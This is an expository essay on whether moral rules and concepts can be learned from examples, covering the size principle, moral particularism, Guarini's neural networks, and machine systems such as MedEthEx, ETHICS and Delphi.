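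Children also need a policy for acts that nobody has mentioned. Most people assume that an act is allowed unless a rule forbids it, and Mikhail builds this assumption into the innate grammar. Nichols thinks that children could infer it from how adults teach. If a teacher who is trying to be helpful lists only prohibitions, children would naturally conclude that everything else is permitted.

Consensus may explain how children come to see some rules as independent of authority. An Australian child who learns that July is a winter month may think this is true everywhere until she sees films in which July is a summer month. Similarly, Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics* that when nearly everyone agrees with a moral claim, people take this as a sign that it holds universally. When opinion is divided, they are more inclined to think the claim is true only relative to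 some group. A child could use the level of agreement to infer that stealing is wrong everywhere but cousin marriage is wrong only relative to some groups, without an innate list of universal rules.

### The size principle

Nichols answers the nativists mainly with an argument from probability. Suppose a child is working out a household rule about toys. The narrow reading forbids only breaking another child's toy, which covers 6 kinds of situation, while the wide reading also forbids letting another child's toy get broken, which brings the total to 12. A parent says "that's against the rule" four times, each time after somebody has broken a toy.

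All four examples fit both readings, but they would be a strange coincidence if the wide one were true. If the parent's examples are a random sample of breaches, any particular situation has a 1 in 6 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 12 chance under the wide one. For four examples, the probabilities are:

narrow: (1/6)^4 = 1/1,296

wide: (1/12)^4 = 1/20,736

The first is 2^4, or 16, times the second. A child who began by thinking the two readings equally likely should now be about 94% sure of the narrow one. By the size principle, the smallest rule that fits the examples gains the most support, and its lead grows exponentially with the number of examples. The child can therefore learn the narrow reading without a parent ever saying that letting a toy get broken is all right. If a parent does once scold the child for letting it happen, that rules out the narrow reading,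 which assigned that example zero probability.

Children seem to reason like this about words. Lopez describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian and took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it applied to three Dalmatians, they took it to mean Dalmatians only.

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that the same principle explains the moral distinctions that nativists consider unteachable. The outcomes you intend are a subset of the outcomes you foresee, so a child whose examples all involve intended harm should prefer the narrower rule, which prohibits only intended harm, and will end up with something like the doctrine of double effect. May warns that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, don't fit this pattern, so any theory of moral learning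 must explain wide rules as well as narrow ones.

The principle contains no ethics, but it assumes that teachers choose their examples at random from all breaches, and the ratio of 16 to 1 depends on this. If the child picks events at random and asks whether each is wrong, both rules predict "wrong" for all four breakages and the ratio is 1 to 1. The learner must also be able to think of both rules, which here means knowing the difference between doing something and letting it happen.

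### Testing the principle on people

Nichols and colleagues found that participants had a strong preference for act-based rules, which forbid producing an outcome but not allowing it. After seeing a single violation, in which someone caused the outcome on purpose, participants concluded that the rule was act-based. This is faster than the size principle alone would suggest, since one case in the toy example gives odds of only 2 to 1, so participants must have already expected rules to be act-based.

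Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people learn to expect new rules to be act-based because most of the rules they have already learned are, whereas a nativist would say that this expectation is inborn. An expectation about a whole class of rules is called an overhypothesis. To test whether evidence could shift this one, they taught some participants three rules that prohibited allowing an outcome and others three act-based rules, then gave everyone a new rule to learn. The first group was more likely to think the new rule prohibited allowing. In another study, three rules that prohibited allowing had more effect than one. In a third, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

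So the expectation changes easily, which makes it more plausible that people learn it. This doesn't prove that they do, because an innate expectation could be just as flexible, and everyone in these studies had already spent years learning rules.

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle more directly. They told 480 adults about an island where two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, live together. The adults saw four members of one group wearing an item such as a ribbon, and heard each time that this was against the rule. Then they judged whether the rule also applied to the other group and to a visitor. Both groups wore the item at the same rate, and only the size of the rule-breakers' group varied. When that group made up 20% of the islanders, 54% of the usable responses restricted the rule to it. This fell to 45% when the group made up 50% of the islanders, and 43%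 when it made up 80%.

The results go in the direction the formula predicts, but the numbers are far from its predictions. Four violations give the same 16 to 1 odds as the toy example when the group makes up half the island, and 625 to 1 when it makes up 20%. So someone calculating without bias would have restricted the rule nearly every time in both conditions. The researchers' analysis also found that people leaned towards rules that apply to everyone.

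They repeated the experiment with 120 children. The seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the size of the groups. The five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody, though their wording of the rule showed some sensitivity to the evidence. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the size principle against Dwyer, whose argument is about children of two and three. Three-year-olds can apply the principle to Dalmatians, but it is less clear that they apply it to rules.

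### A learner that loves its caregiver

Sorting acts is only part of what children learn. They also learn how much to care about different people, and Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a computer model of this. In the model, a moral theory is a set of weights on six principles: care for yourself, for your kin, for your own group, for everyone, for people who cooperate with you, and for members of a wider cooperative community. The value that person *i* puts on person *j* is:

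α(i,j) = φ(i,j) + Σ w(p) × f(p,i,j)

Here f is 1 if principle *p* applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, w is the weight *i* gives that principle, and φ is any special attachment *i* has to *j*. Suppose Dora gives kin a weight of 0.4, her own group 0.2 and everyone 0.1, keeps the other 0.3 for herself, and has no special attachments. Her brother, who belongs to her group, gets 0.7, a neighbour from the group gets 0.3, and a foreigner gets 0.1.

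The learner observes people's choices and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to infer the weights that best explain them. If Dora gives up something to help her brother, the learner can predict how she will treat a sister it has never seen. In a simulated society of 20 people, the learner saw up to 2,000 choices, mostly by its own family and group. It soon worked out their weights, but its estimates of the other group's weights remained very uncertain.

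A learner can know what other people value without sharing those values, so the model includes a further step that changes the weight the learner itself gives to each person. The learner starts with an attachment to one caregiver and moves its own weights towards the caregiver's. If the caregiver cares about the whole group, the learner begins to value the group's members and is then influenced by their weights too. Its attachments can also change its weights in ways nobody taught it. A learner that comes to love one outsider, as Huckleberry Finn does Jim, can make its weights consistent with that feeling by giving more weight to people in general. But the same mechanism leads a learner that comes to hate someone to value a narrower range of people.

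This is an impressive account of how a child might get from one loved person to a view about strangers, but the learner starts with far more than a clean slate. It has the six principles from the start, knows who is kin and who belongs to which group, and assumes that other people act roughly in line with their values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow that a child might learn some of the principles from a richer set of possibilities. They hold more firmly that the inclination to give other people's welfare some weight belongs to the universal core of human morality and doesn't need to be inferred. Their results come from simulations, which show that such a learner would work but don't show that children learn this way.

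### What a machine could take from this

Using the size principle doesn't require feelings, so a machine could do it as well as a child. Ordinary supervised training doesn't include the principle, because it only scores whether verdicts match labels, and both readings of the toy rule match all four labels. Engineers could add it, but they would need to be careful about where the examples came from. If the teachers happened to write only about thefts between neighbours, a machine that treated their stories as a random sample of wrongs would infer that stealing from strangers is fine. A teacher can prevent this by labelling some cases "permissible" and some thefts from strangers "wrong", though most children get less help than this.

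A plain set of labels would also leave out other things that help children. If Prinz is right, children learn the difference between kicking and wearing pyjamas partly from how angry people get, and a single label, "wrong", removes that clue. If one team wrote all the labels to one set of guidelines, the labels would contain no disagreement, and the team's dress code would look as universal as its ban on theft. The teachers would have to record how serious each act was and whether permission would make it acceptable, and include the judgements of people who disagree with them.

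A machine's lack of distress is harder to make up for. When a child snatches a toy and the other child howls, the first child learns from the howl without an adult's help, and this happens many times a day. A machine that learns only from labels has only the examples that people label for it. Engineers could add a penalty for causing signs of distress, but the machine would still lack an ethical concept, since a vaccination makes a baby scream and a well-hidden theft upsets nobody. They could also build in something like a child's attachment to a caregiver by setting one φ above zero, but they would have to choose the caregiver.

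Prinz would say that no such machine could make moral judgements, because on Prinz's view they are made of emotions like guilt and anger. Prinz's evidence includes psychopaths, who have weak negative emotions and reportedly treat moral rules as conventions. But this view is about what it takes to condemn an act, and a machine might learn to sort acts correctly without condemning any of them.

May suggests that machines could test Nichols's theory, since their failure to learn moral rules under the conditions children learn in would count against it.

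## Do right and wrong acts share a pattern that examples can teach?

A learner can find a pattern in wrong acts only if there is one, and it isn't obvious that there is. A forged signature, a punch and a cruel nickname are all wrong, but they look nothing alike, and plenty of other signatures, punches and nicknames are harmless. If wrong acts share nothing except being wrong, a learner can't use the acts its teachers labelled to judge a new one.

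Philosophers who argue about this divide into generalists, who think morality depends on principles, and particularists, who deny it. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, distinguishes two kinds of principle. An overall principle, such as "every act that breaks a promise is wrong", settles the verdict. A contributory principle, such as "breaking a promise always counts against an act", gives a reason that other considerations can outweigh. Particularists reject both kinds.

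### Reasons that change sides

The particularists' main argument is that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, a view philosophers call holism about reasons. Giving someone pleasure usually makes an act better, but not if the person is a sadist enjoying a victim's pain. A promise is usually a reason to do what you promised, but not if someone obtained it by fraud. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, gives the example of wiping a torturer's brow, which is considerate but not a better act for that reason.

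Holism rules out one simple design for a moral machine. Suppose the machine scores acts by adding up fixed weights, where p is 1 if the act pleases an onlooker and s is 1 if the onlooker is a sadist watching someone suffer:

score = a × p + b × s

Pleasing the onlooker always changes this score by a, whoever the onlooker is. The designers can fix this with one more term:

score = a × p + b × s + c × p × s

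Now pleasure adds a in ordinary cases and a + c when the onlooker is a sadist, so it counts against the act if c is negative and larger in magnitude than a. Neural networks can learn combinations like this from examples. Generalists make the same point about principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), they argue that Kant, who was not a particularist, arguably counted a person's happiness in an act's favour only when the moral law allowed it. To cast doubt on whether a machine can learn ethics from examples, a particularist therefore needs the stronger claim that no manageable set of such terms would cover all the cases.

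### Finite lessons, endless cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against that stronger claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides the act was right. After learning that many more people died as a result, the person judges it wrong again. Each change of mind follows a new piece of descriptive information, meaning a fact one can state without moral words.

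Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument in detail. In outline:

1. People learn a word like "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and do so consistently.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people pick up and recognise again.
4. Moral words apply because of how things are descriptively, so acts that are alike in their descriptive features get the same verdict unless there is a good reason why not.
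5. The common element must therefore be a pattern in the descriptive features, though it may be enormously complicated.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single feature. Wittgenstein pointed out that games seem to have nothing in common, only overlapping resemblances. Suppose there are four games, and the first two share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the last two share F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four games then have F1, F2 or F3, and that this counts as a pattern. Being one of those four games wouldn't count, because a list of the games can't be used to recognise a fifth, as the list of features can.

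Step 4 alone doesn't guarantee a learnable pattern. In the earlier example of acts with ten yes/no features, it guarantees only that a table of 1,024 verdicts exists, and the table might have no regularities. Both sides in the debate agree that such a table wouldn't amount to a moral principle. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which is convincing only to the extent that the alternatives to it are bad.

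If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a machine that takes in the same descriptive facts as people has a pattern to find, even if it starts with no ethical concepts. That is encouraging, but the pattern may not be simple, and the machine's inductive bias may not lead to it.

### Dancy's reply

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) had already offered a different explanation. He argues against the charge that people could learn moral concepts from examples only if the examples were similar in ways that particularists can't accept. Tsu explains that this reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare new things with typical members of a category instead of checking for a feature that every member has. Dancy also suggested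 that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles.

On this view, an experienced judge knows the various differences that a feature like cruelty can make. Dancy compares this to knowing the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four", in "the smoke rose higher and higher", and when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says "And what do you think you are doing?" No core meaning covers all three, but competent speakers understand each one. A judge likewise learns from past cases what to look out for in a new one, though the past cases don't determine the verdict.

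This is a convincing description of good judgement, but it still involves a pattern, because "close enough to a robin" is itself a descriptive condition, though a vague one. A trained network uses a fixed set of numbers to turn a description into a verdict, so whatever it has learned is a pattern in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's undemanding sense. Dancy could accept that and still insist that nobody can write the pattern down as a principle. Both sides could therefore be right about a machine. Training would have a pattern to find, but no list of principles could replace the training, and the teachers would need to include cases in which familiar features affect the verdict in unusual ways.

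In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who builds neural networks, calls a principle "surveyable" if it is short enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, but Guarini estimates that the code of one version of the Debian operating system would fill about that many, and computers run it without difficulty. Neural networks also regularly pick up patterns that nobody can state. This weakens an objection that Tsu takes from Jay Garfield, that if people did pick up a common pattern, it would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for "game".

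### A shape only insiders can see

John McDowell argues that even with a very long list of the acts a moral word applies to, there might be no way to group exactly those acts together in purely descriptive terms. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of moral concepts. People who use the word can apply it to new cases because they share interests and feelings, and so see the point of the grouping. Tsu's example is a Chinese man, no longer young, who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. People who grew up with the idea of filial piety recognise his act as an instance of it, but an outsider could watch several such dances, notice everything they had in common, and still not understand why they counted as filial piety.

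The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this claim, with very different consequences for a machine. In the weaker version, no descriptive shape is part of the word's meaning, but someone who knew which acts the word covered might still discover one. Engineers who didn't share the outlook then couldn't write the rule in advance, but a machine could learn it from labels supplied by people who did.

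The stronger claim is that there is no descriptive shape. If that is true, labels would help only with acts very like those already labelled, and a machine that had seen 100,000 examples would do no better on an unfamiliar kind of act than one that had seen 1,000. Researchers can test this by leaving whole kinds of conduct out of training and checking whether errors on them fall as the machine sees more examples. Falling errors would count against the stronger claim but wouldn't refute McDowell, who, as Tsu notes, claims only that there need not be a shape.

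Tsu also uses jade to show that one word can cover things with no common nature. Jadeite and nephrite differ in structure and chemistry, and often in colour, but people call both jade. The example works less well as a point about learning. Someone who had seen only jadeite could recognise nephrite as jade only if the two were alike in some way, such as in how they look. If they weren't, a teacher would have to label some nephrite as jade too.

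McDowell's view leaves another way for a machine to learn. If "wrong" groups acts by how people with a certain upbringing respond to them, the pattern depends on both the acts and the people. A machine would then also need to learn about people, including what humiliates them and what they accept as an apology. This makes it more likely to learn "what my teachers call wrong" instead of "what is wrong", though McDowell might not think the two are so different.

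### Jack, Jill and the violinist

Guarini took up Dancy's suggestion about neural networks and built some. Graff (2024) reports in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that an early network learned the moral intuitions of 60 college students and extended them to new examples with some accuracy. A later version, the Moral Case Classifier, judged short stories in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. A story could also include any of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight consequences, such as saving the lives of many innocent people.

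Guarini gave the network each story one phrase at a time. The network had 8 input units, 24 hidden units that built up a representation of the story, and 24 more that kept a copy of that representation while the next phrase came in. A single output unit had a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training worked far better when the network received targets throughout the story rather than only at the end, and some networks couldn't learn the task without the earlier targets.

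The most interesting stories came from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself, and compared this to abortion after rape. Many people object that disconnecting yourself only lets the violinist die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini trained the network to agree with the objectors, treating it as permissible to let someone die to escape an imposed burden but not to kill someone to escape it.

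The network trained on 59 cases and was tested on 267. The training set had only four cases of killing to escape a burden and four of letting someone die for the same reason. The test set had 33 of each, and the network classified all 66 consistently with its training cases. It did generalise, although every test case recombined phrases from the training set.

Guarini then investigated how the network produced these verdicts. It might have counted killing against an act and escaping a burden in the act's favour, with killing weighing more. Or it might have treated "killing to escape a burden" as an indivisible whole, as an extreme holist might expect. When Guarini gave it only "Jack kills Jill", which it had never been directly trained on, it classified the act as impermissible. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless input, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and escaped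 a burden, the output was "permissible". Both results fit the first explanation.

The hidden units gave further evidence. Their 24 values place each story in a 24-dimensional space, and Guarini looked for the direction in which the stories varied most. That direction separated the permissible stories from the impermissible ones, much like the moral directions that researchers have since found inside language models. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a story towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escaping a burden and relieving extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

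The network classified one killing story as impermissible, but the point representing it was closer to the permissible stories than to the impermissible ones, on a measure that allows for how spread out each group is. Guarini suggests that escaping the burden outweighed killing in the hidden units, and that the connections to the output reversed the balance. People can be in a similar position when they think abortion after rape is wrong but still find the violinist example somewhat persuasive.

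### Why Guarini thinks particularists underrate principles

Guarini explains these results using contributory principles. One is that killing always counts against an act, though how much it counts can vary. If "killing to escape a burden" were an indivisible whole, we couldn't explain why escaping the burden moved the story towards the permissible ones.

Principles seem even more useful for changing a verdict than for reaching one. Guarini considered a method that uses contrast cases, which differ in one feature and get opposite verdicts. If that feature can't justify the difference, one of the verdicts has to change. In the violinist debate, for example, someone might condemn killing to escape a burden but accept letting someone die to escape the same burden. Anyone who defends both verdicts will probably say that killing is worse than letting die, which looks like a principle. Philosophers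 call the wider process, in which verdicts and principles correct each other, reflective equilibrium. The network could not take part in it unaided. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts that the network can't give reasons to itself or anyone else, and proposes that a separate process could use its similarity space to reason about cases.

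Dancy answers that a person can say killing makes the difference between these two cases without claiming that it would make the same difference in every other pair. A feature that mattered in one case is worth checking for in the next, and that may be all contrast cases require.

The network is weak evidence against Dancy. Guarini's results count most clearly against the view that cases are indivisible wholes, and Guarini treats Dancy's holism as more moderate. The designers also described the stories in ready-made phrases like "kills" and "self-defence". If each phrase counted the same way in all the labels, the network could fit them by learning only contributory principles. A better test would include features that count in favour of some acts and against others, or at least differ in their effect. Guarini suggests premeditation, which makes killing worse in a bank robbery but may make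 it less bad in a war of self-defence, if the careful planning is meant to keep the killing lawful.

### Churchland on moral skill

Paul Churchland draws the broader lesson from neural networks that human moral skill consists of well-tuned connections between brain cells. In *Rules*, he argues that other animals have moral norms and even moral retribution but no language, so stated rules can't guide them.

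Churchland illustrates this with a small network that recognises emotions. An image of a face activates 4,096 cells, each connected to 80 cells in a second layer, which feeds five final cells, one for each emotion. Training adjusts the connections until the right cell responds to each face, without anyone writing a rule about mouths or eyebrows. Churchland thinks that people learn to see evasion, kindness and coming trouble in the same way, using many more layers of cells and years of dealing with others.

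This is good support for the idea that a learner can sort conduct without being told any principles, but it doesn't show that the conduct has no pattern. Training can tune the connections only because happy faces resemble one another. People can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. Smiles share a shape that a camera can record, but a fraud and a beating have no such shape in common, so the face example makes sorting conduct look easier than it is.

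### Concepts as regions

Rosch's prototypes and Guarini's network suggest another way to think about a moral concept, as a region in a space where similar acts are close together. Each region surrounds one or more clear cases, and a new act gets the verdict of the nearest clear case. The region can have a definite boundary even if nobody can state it as a principle.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as near. Suppose we rate acts from 0 to 10 for harm and for deceit. A mild practical joke, which is clearly permissible, scores 1 and 1. A swindle that ruins a pensioner, which is clearly wrong, scores 9 and 7. Lying on a form to get a small refund scores 2 and 6. If we add up the differences, the lie is 1 + 5 = 6 from the joke and 7 + 1 = 8 from the swindle, so it is classed as permissible. If deceit counts double, the distances are 1 + 10 = 11 and 7 + 2 = 9, so the lie is classed as wrong,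 even though the clear cases have not changed.

A learner can get some of its sense of similarity from labels. Guarini never told the network which stories were similar, but it developed a similarity space as it learned to sort them. In the refund example, one label on the lie would rule out equal weights. But many similarity measures will fit any set of labels, and Guarini knew of no evidence about which one matches human judgements of moral similarity. A learner whose sense of similarity differs from ours could agree with us about every clear case and still disagree with us about new ones.

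### Does a learner have to live as we do?

Graff thinks this is a serious risk, and argues from Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. As with "grue", people can continue any finite set of examples in endless ways, and adding a rule doesn't help, because they can interpret that in endless ways too. People still mostly agree on how to continue, because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. Graff takes this to include a common biology, which makes us look where someone points and flinch at the same things, and an upbringing that teaches us to recognise a rebuke or an apology. Neural networks have neither, and a label like "wrong" comes without the tone of voice or the "how would you feel?" that helps a child understand.

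Graff cites image classifiers as evidence. A network that correctly identifies a picture of a panda may call it a gibbon after a change too slight to matter to a human eye. A machine that learns to tell right acts from wrong ones might likewise do it well and still make mistakes no human would make.

Graff's main worry is how we could tell whether a machine had learned to do the right thing often enough, though Graff doesn't claim that it never could. When people make a moral mistake, we explain it to them, and their reply gives us some idea of whether they have understood. With a network, Graff argues, all we can do is add more examples and look at the statistics, and that kind of evidence fits many different continuations of the pattern.

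More examples might make strange generalisations rarer. Graff concedes that adding examples has worked fairly well for images and language, but thinks moral situations are much harder to turn into training data. What someone should do may depend on what they see and hear, and on memories they share with the people involved. For example, a care robot whose elderly patient refuses his medicine has to decide whether to tell his family. The right choice depends on how clearly he is thinking and on whether his relatives are caring or overbearing, which may show only in how they speak to him. This is a good reason to give the robot more information, but not to think it lacks the concept of wrong, since a human nurse on her first day wouldn't know about the family either.

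Wittgenstein's own examples of rule-following were mostly about using words and continuing mathematical patterns. The best reply to Graff starts from the fact that language models have learned to do both without human bodies or childhoods. So whatever a form of life contributes to learning these practices, a learner can get enough of it in some other way. In terms of the no-free-lunch theorems, a form of life supplies an inductive bias, and the argument doesn't show that only a human life can supply the right one. Language models also train on enormous quantities of stories, quarrels and letters of apology, which record much of our form of life, including what people find outrageous and what they forgive.

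But that reply helps a language model, whose training text contains many moral verdicts, much more than it helps a learner that starts from a clean slate. Graff's objection applies almost fully to a learner with only general biases and a set of labels. Before teaching it ethics, its teachers could give it descriptions of human life with the moral verdicts removed, so that it could learn what hurts people and what they hope for. It is unclear how much of those descriptions would be left, because most accounts of a betrayal or a reconciliation also convey who was in the wrong.

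Graff's worry about how to tell whether a machine has understood is harder to answer. Graff says we can't ask a network to imagine a situation from someone else's point of view. We can ask a language model, and it will usually give a sensible answer. But, as with Turing's follow-up questions, that answer may have little to do with what produces the model's verdicts. Its teachers would still have to test it on new cases, preferably ones where the concept they meant to teach gives a different verdict from other concepts that fit the same examples.

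## What moral distinctions have machines learned so far?

Machines that have learned moral distinctions differ mostly in how much ethics they started with. The earliest started with a list of duties and learned only how to balance them. The most recent started as untrained networks with no ethical concepts, but they learned from text full of people's moral judgments.

### Six numbers and a verdict

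Michael and Susan Anderson's 2000s program MedEthEx gave advice on one kind of medical dilemma. A health-care worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind, or accept the refusal.

The Andersons took three duties from a standard list in medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, and doing good. Each action got a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. For each pair of actions, the program received six numbers and a verdict on which action was better, with no description of the patient.

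Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because he has confused it with a drug that once made him ill, and his infection will get worse without it. His refusal isn't fully autonomous, because it rests on a mistake. The scores might be:

| | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | −2 | +2 | +2 |

The program's rule is a set of clauses, each setting minimum values for the differences. A clause might favour trying again if the difference is at least −2 for autonomy and at least +1 for harm, as in this case. If the patient had understood everything and refused out of lifelong religious conviction, accepting the refusal would score +2 for autonomy. The autonomy difference would then be −3, so this clause would no longer favour trying again.

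The program started from the hypothesis that every action is better than every other. It then added and tightened clauses until the resulting rule fitted all the examples and excluded the same examples with the actions swapped. The dilemma had only 18 possible cases under the Andersons' scoring, and they used four for training. The program concluded that the worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. This rule gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14 cases.

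The Andersons believed nobody had stated this rule before. They reused it in EthEl, a program that decided when to remind an elderly patient to take medicine and when to report a refusal. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur. EthEl raised the scores as the hours passed, until the rule favoured a reminder.

Four examples were enough because the program had little left to learn. Whoever enters −1 under "avoiding harm" has already decided that a worsening infection is a harm, that harm counts against an action, and roughly how much. The program learned only how to weigh the three duties against one another, so it was far from starting with a clean slate. But unlike most of its successors, it could cite the rule behind its advice, an ability the Andersons considered essential.

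### Asking the crowd

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that uses ordinary sentences instead of numbers. For the part on everyday morality, paid online workers wrote pairs of short first-person stories in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in one but not the other. Other workers then labelled the stories again, and the researchers removed those that caused much disagreement. They also added longer stories from Reddit.

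Other parts of ETHICS test more specific ideas, such as what makes a good excuse. If someone asks you to walk their dog now, it is reasonable to reply that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. Many examples come in sets that differ by only a few words, which makes it harder for a model to judge them correctly from the topic alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues described the performance of 2020 language models fine-tuned on these examples as low but promising. The researchers meant the cases to be easy and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. All their workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. The researchers thought the collection was large enough to test what a pretrained model already knew about ethics, but too small to teach it that knowledge. If they were right, 130,000 labels would be too few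 for a clean-slate learner.

The best-known attempt to teach a machine everyday morality is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they took a language model that already had some training in common-sense questions and fine-tuned it on 1.7 million moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. The judgements came from four existing collections, including the short stories in ETHICS. The team also used software to add negated statements, questions and untidily punctuated variants, so there were fewer than 1.7 million separate human verdicts.

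On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched the crowd's labels 92.8% of the time. It also handled context well. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The team wrote 259 situations to test this ability. Whenever added context made people's verdicts harsher or milder, Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction, but by the right amount only about three-quarters of the time.

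It is hard to say how much of Delphi's ability to draw moral distinctions came from its labels. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the model reached 86.9% accuracy with just 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000. The other 99.9% added about six percentage points. A network without pretraining couldn't have learned what bears, libraries and funerals are from 2,000 sentences, so pretraining must have supplied most of what Delphi needed. But Delphi's scores don't show whether pretraining supplied knowledge of things like bears, knowledge of what people condemn, or both.

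Jiang and colleagues conclude instead that ordinary language models lack moral sense and need explicit moral teaching. Their evidence is that GPT-3, a general language model from OpenAI, agreed with the labels only 60.2% of the time, and the later GPT-4 only 79.5%. But GPT-3's agreement rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some labelled examples in its prompt, which doesn't change the model itself. Much of the apparent lack of moral sense was probably uncertainty about what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

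### Stolen lawnmowers and other mistakes

Delphi labelled mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour as "rude". The mistake was predictable because its training data, the Norm Bank, deliberately mixes morality with manners. The Norm Bank's makers agree with psychologists who deny that there is a coherent line between the two. Yet three-year-olds already treat hitting someone differently from breaking a dress code. A machine trained on labels like "rude" and "wrong", without information about how serious each one is, can easily apply the milder label to a theft.

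Other mistakes came from questions unlike any in the training examples. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes asking Delphi about spending various amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi judged $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the team also found that Delphi had trouble with acts that might be illegal. For instance, being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The team's journal article gives genocide that creates jobs as an example of a question that people can reason through but Delphi can get wrong.

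Researchers measured prejudice in Delphi by combining 38 statements of human rights with 213 kinds of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the resulting statements. The rate was highest, about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the disagreement may therefore have described how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them, but we can't tell which from a one-word verdict.

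Delphi was also most accurate about the customs of the people whose judgments it was trained on. It correctly classified a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

### What became of Delphi

Almost immediately, visitors to Delphi's website got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, as Carnegie Council recounts. Within days the site had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms before asking anything. People kept using it, and it received more than four million queries, according to a revised version of the 2021 paper.

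The team picked about 78,000 of those queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and paid people to correct the answers. It then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the corrections as well as the original data. Delphi+ replaced the original on the website and roughly halved the errors in the human rights test. Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, added ten written rules such as "do not kill" and chose the overall verdict that best fitted both the rules and Delphi's own answers about each part of a situation. Its accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on hostile questions from the website and fell by 2 points on the Norm Bank. The gain is small, but it supports the old expectation that a bottom-up learner would need some top-down principles to check it.

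*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025, more than three years after the website opened. The article describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of American participants. This is more modest than some of the early publicity, which called Delphi a "moral machine". The project's code page, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, makes the programs public, provides the Norm Bank to people who fill in a form, and lists the lead author as the contact for the trained model. The code was last changed in February 2025.

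### Is it only majority opinion?

One objection to ETHICS and Delphi is that the machines learn what most people say is wrong, which may not be what is wrong. If the Norm Bank's workers had lived in a society that approved of slavery, the same training would have produced a machine that labeled slavery acceptable, and its score would have been just as high.

This is a correct account of what Delphi does, and its makers say much the same. They call their approach descriptive, don't endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and accept that a model trained on crowd opinion will pick up the crowd's shared prejudices. They model the project on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 procedure for finding patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice must sometimes override those judgements, which Delphi cannot do by itself.

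The objection is less damaging to the claim that machines can learn ethical concepts, because Delphi extended its teachers' verdicts to cases they had not labelled. Children in a slave-owning society would also have learned its concept of wrong, and some of them went on to reject slavery. Delphi has no way to take that further step of noticing that some of its labels conflict with the rest.

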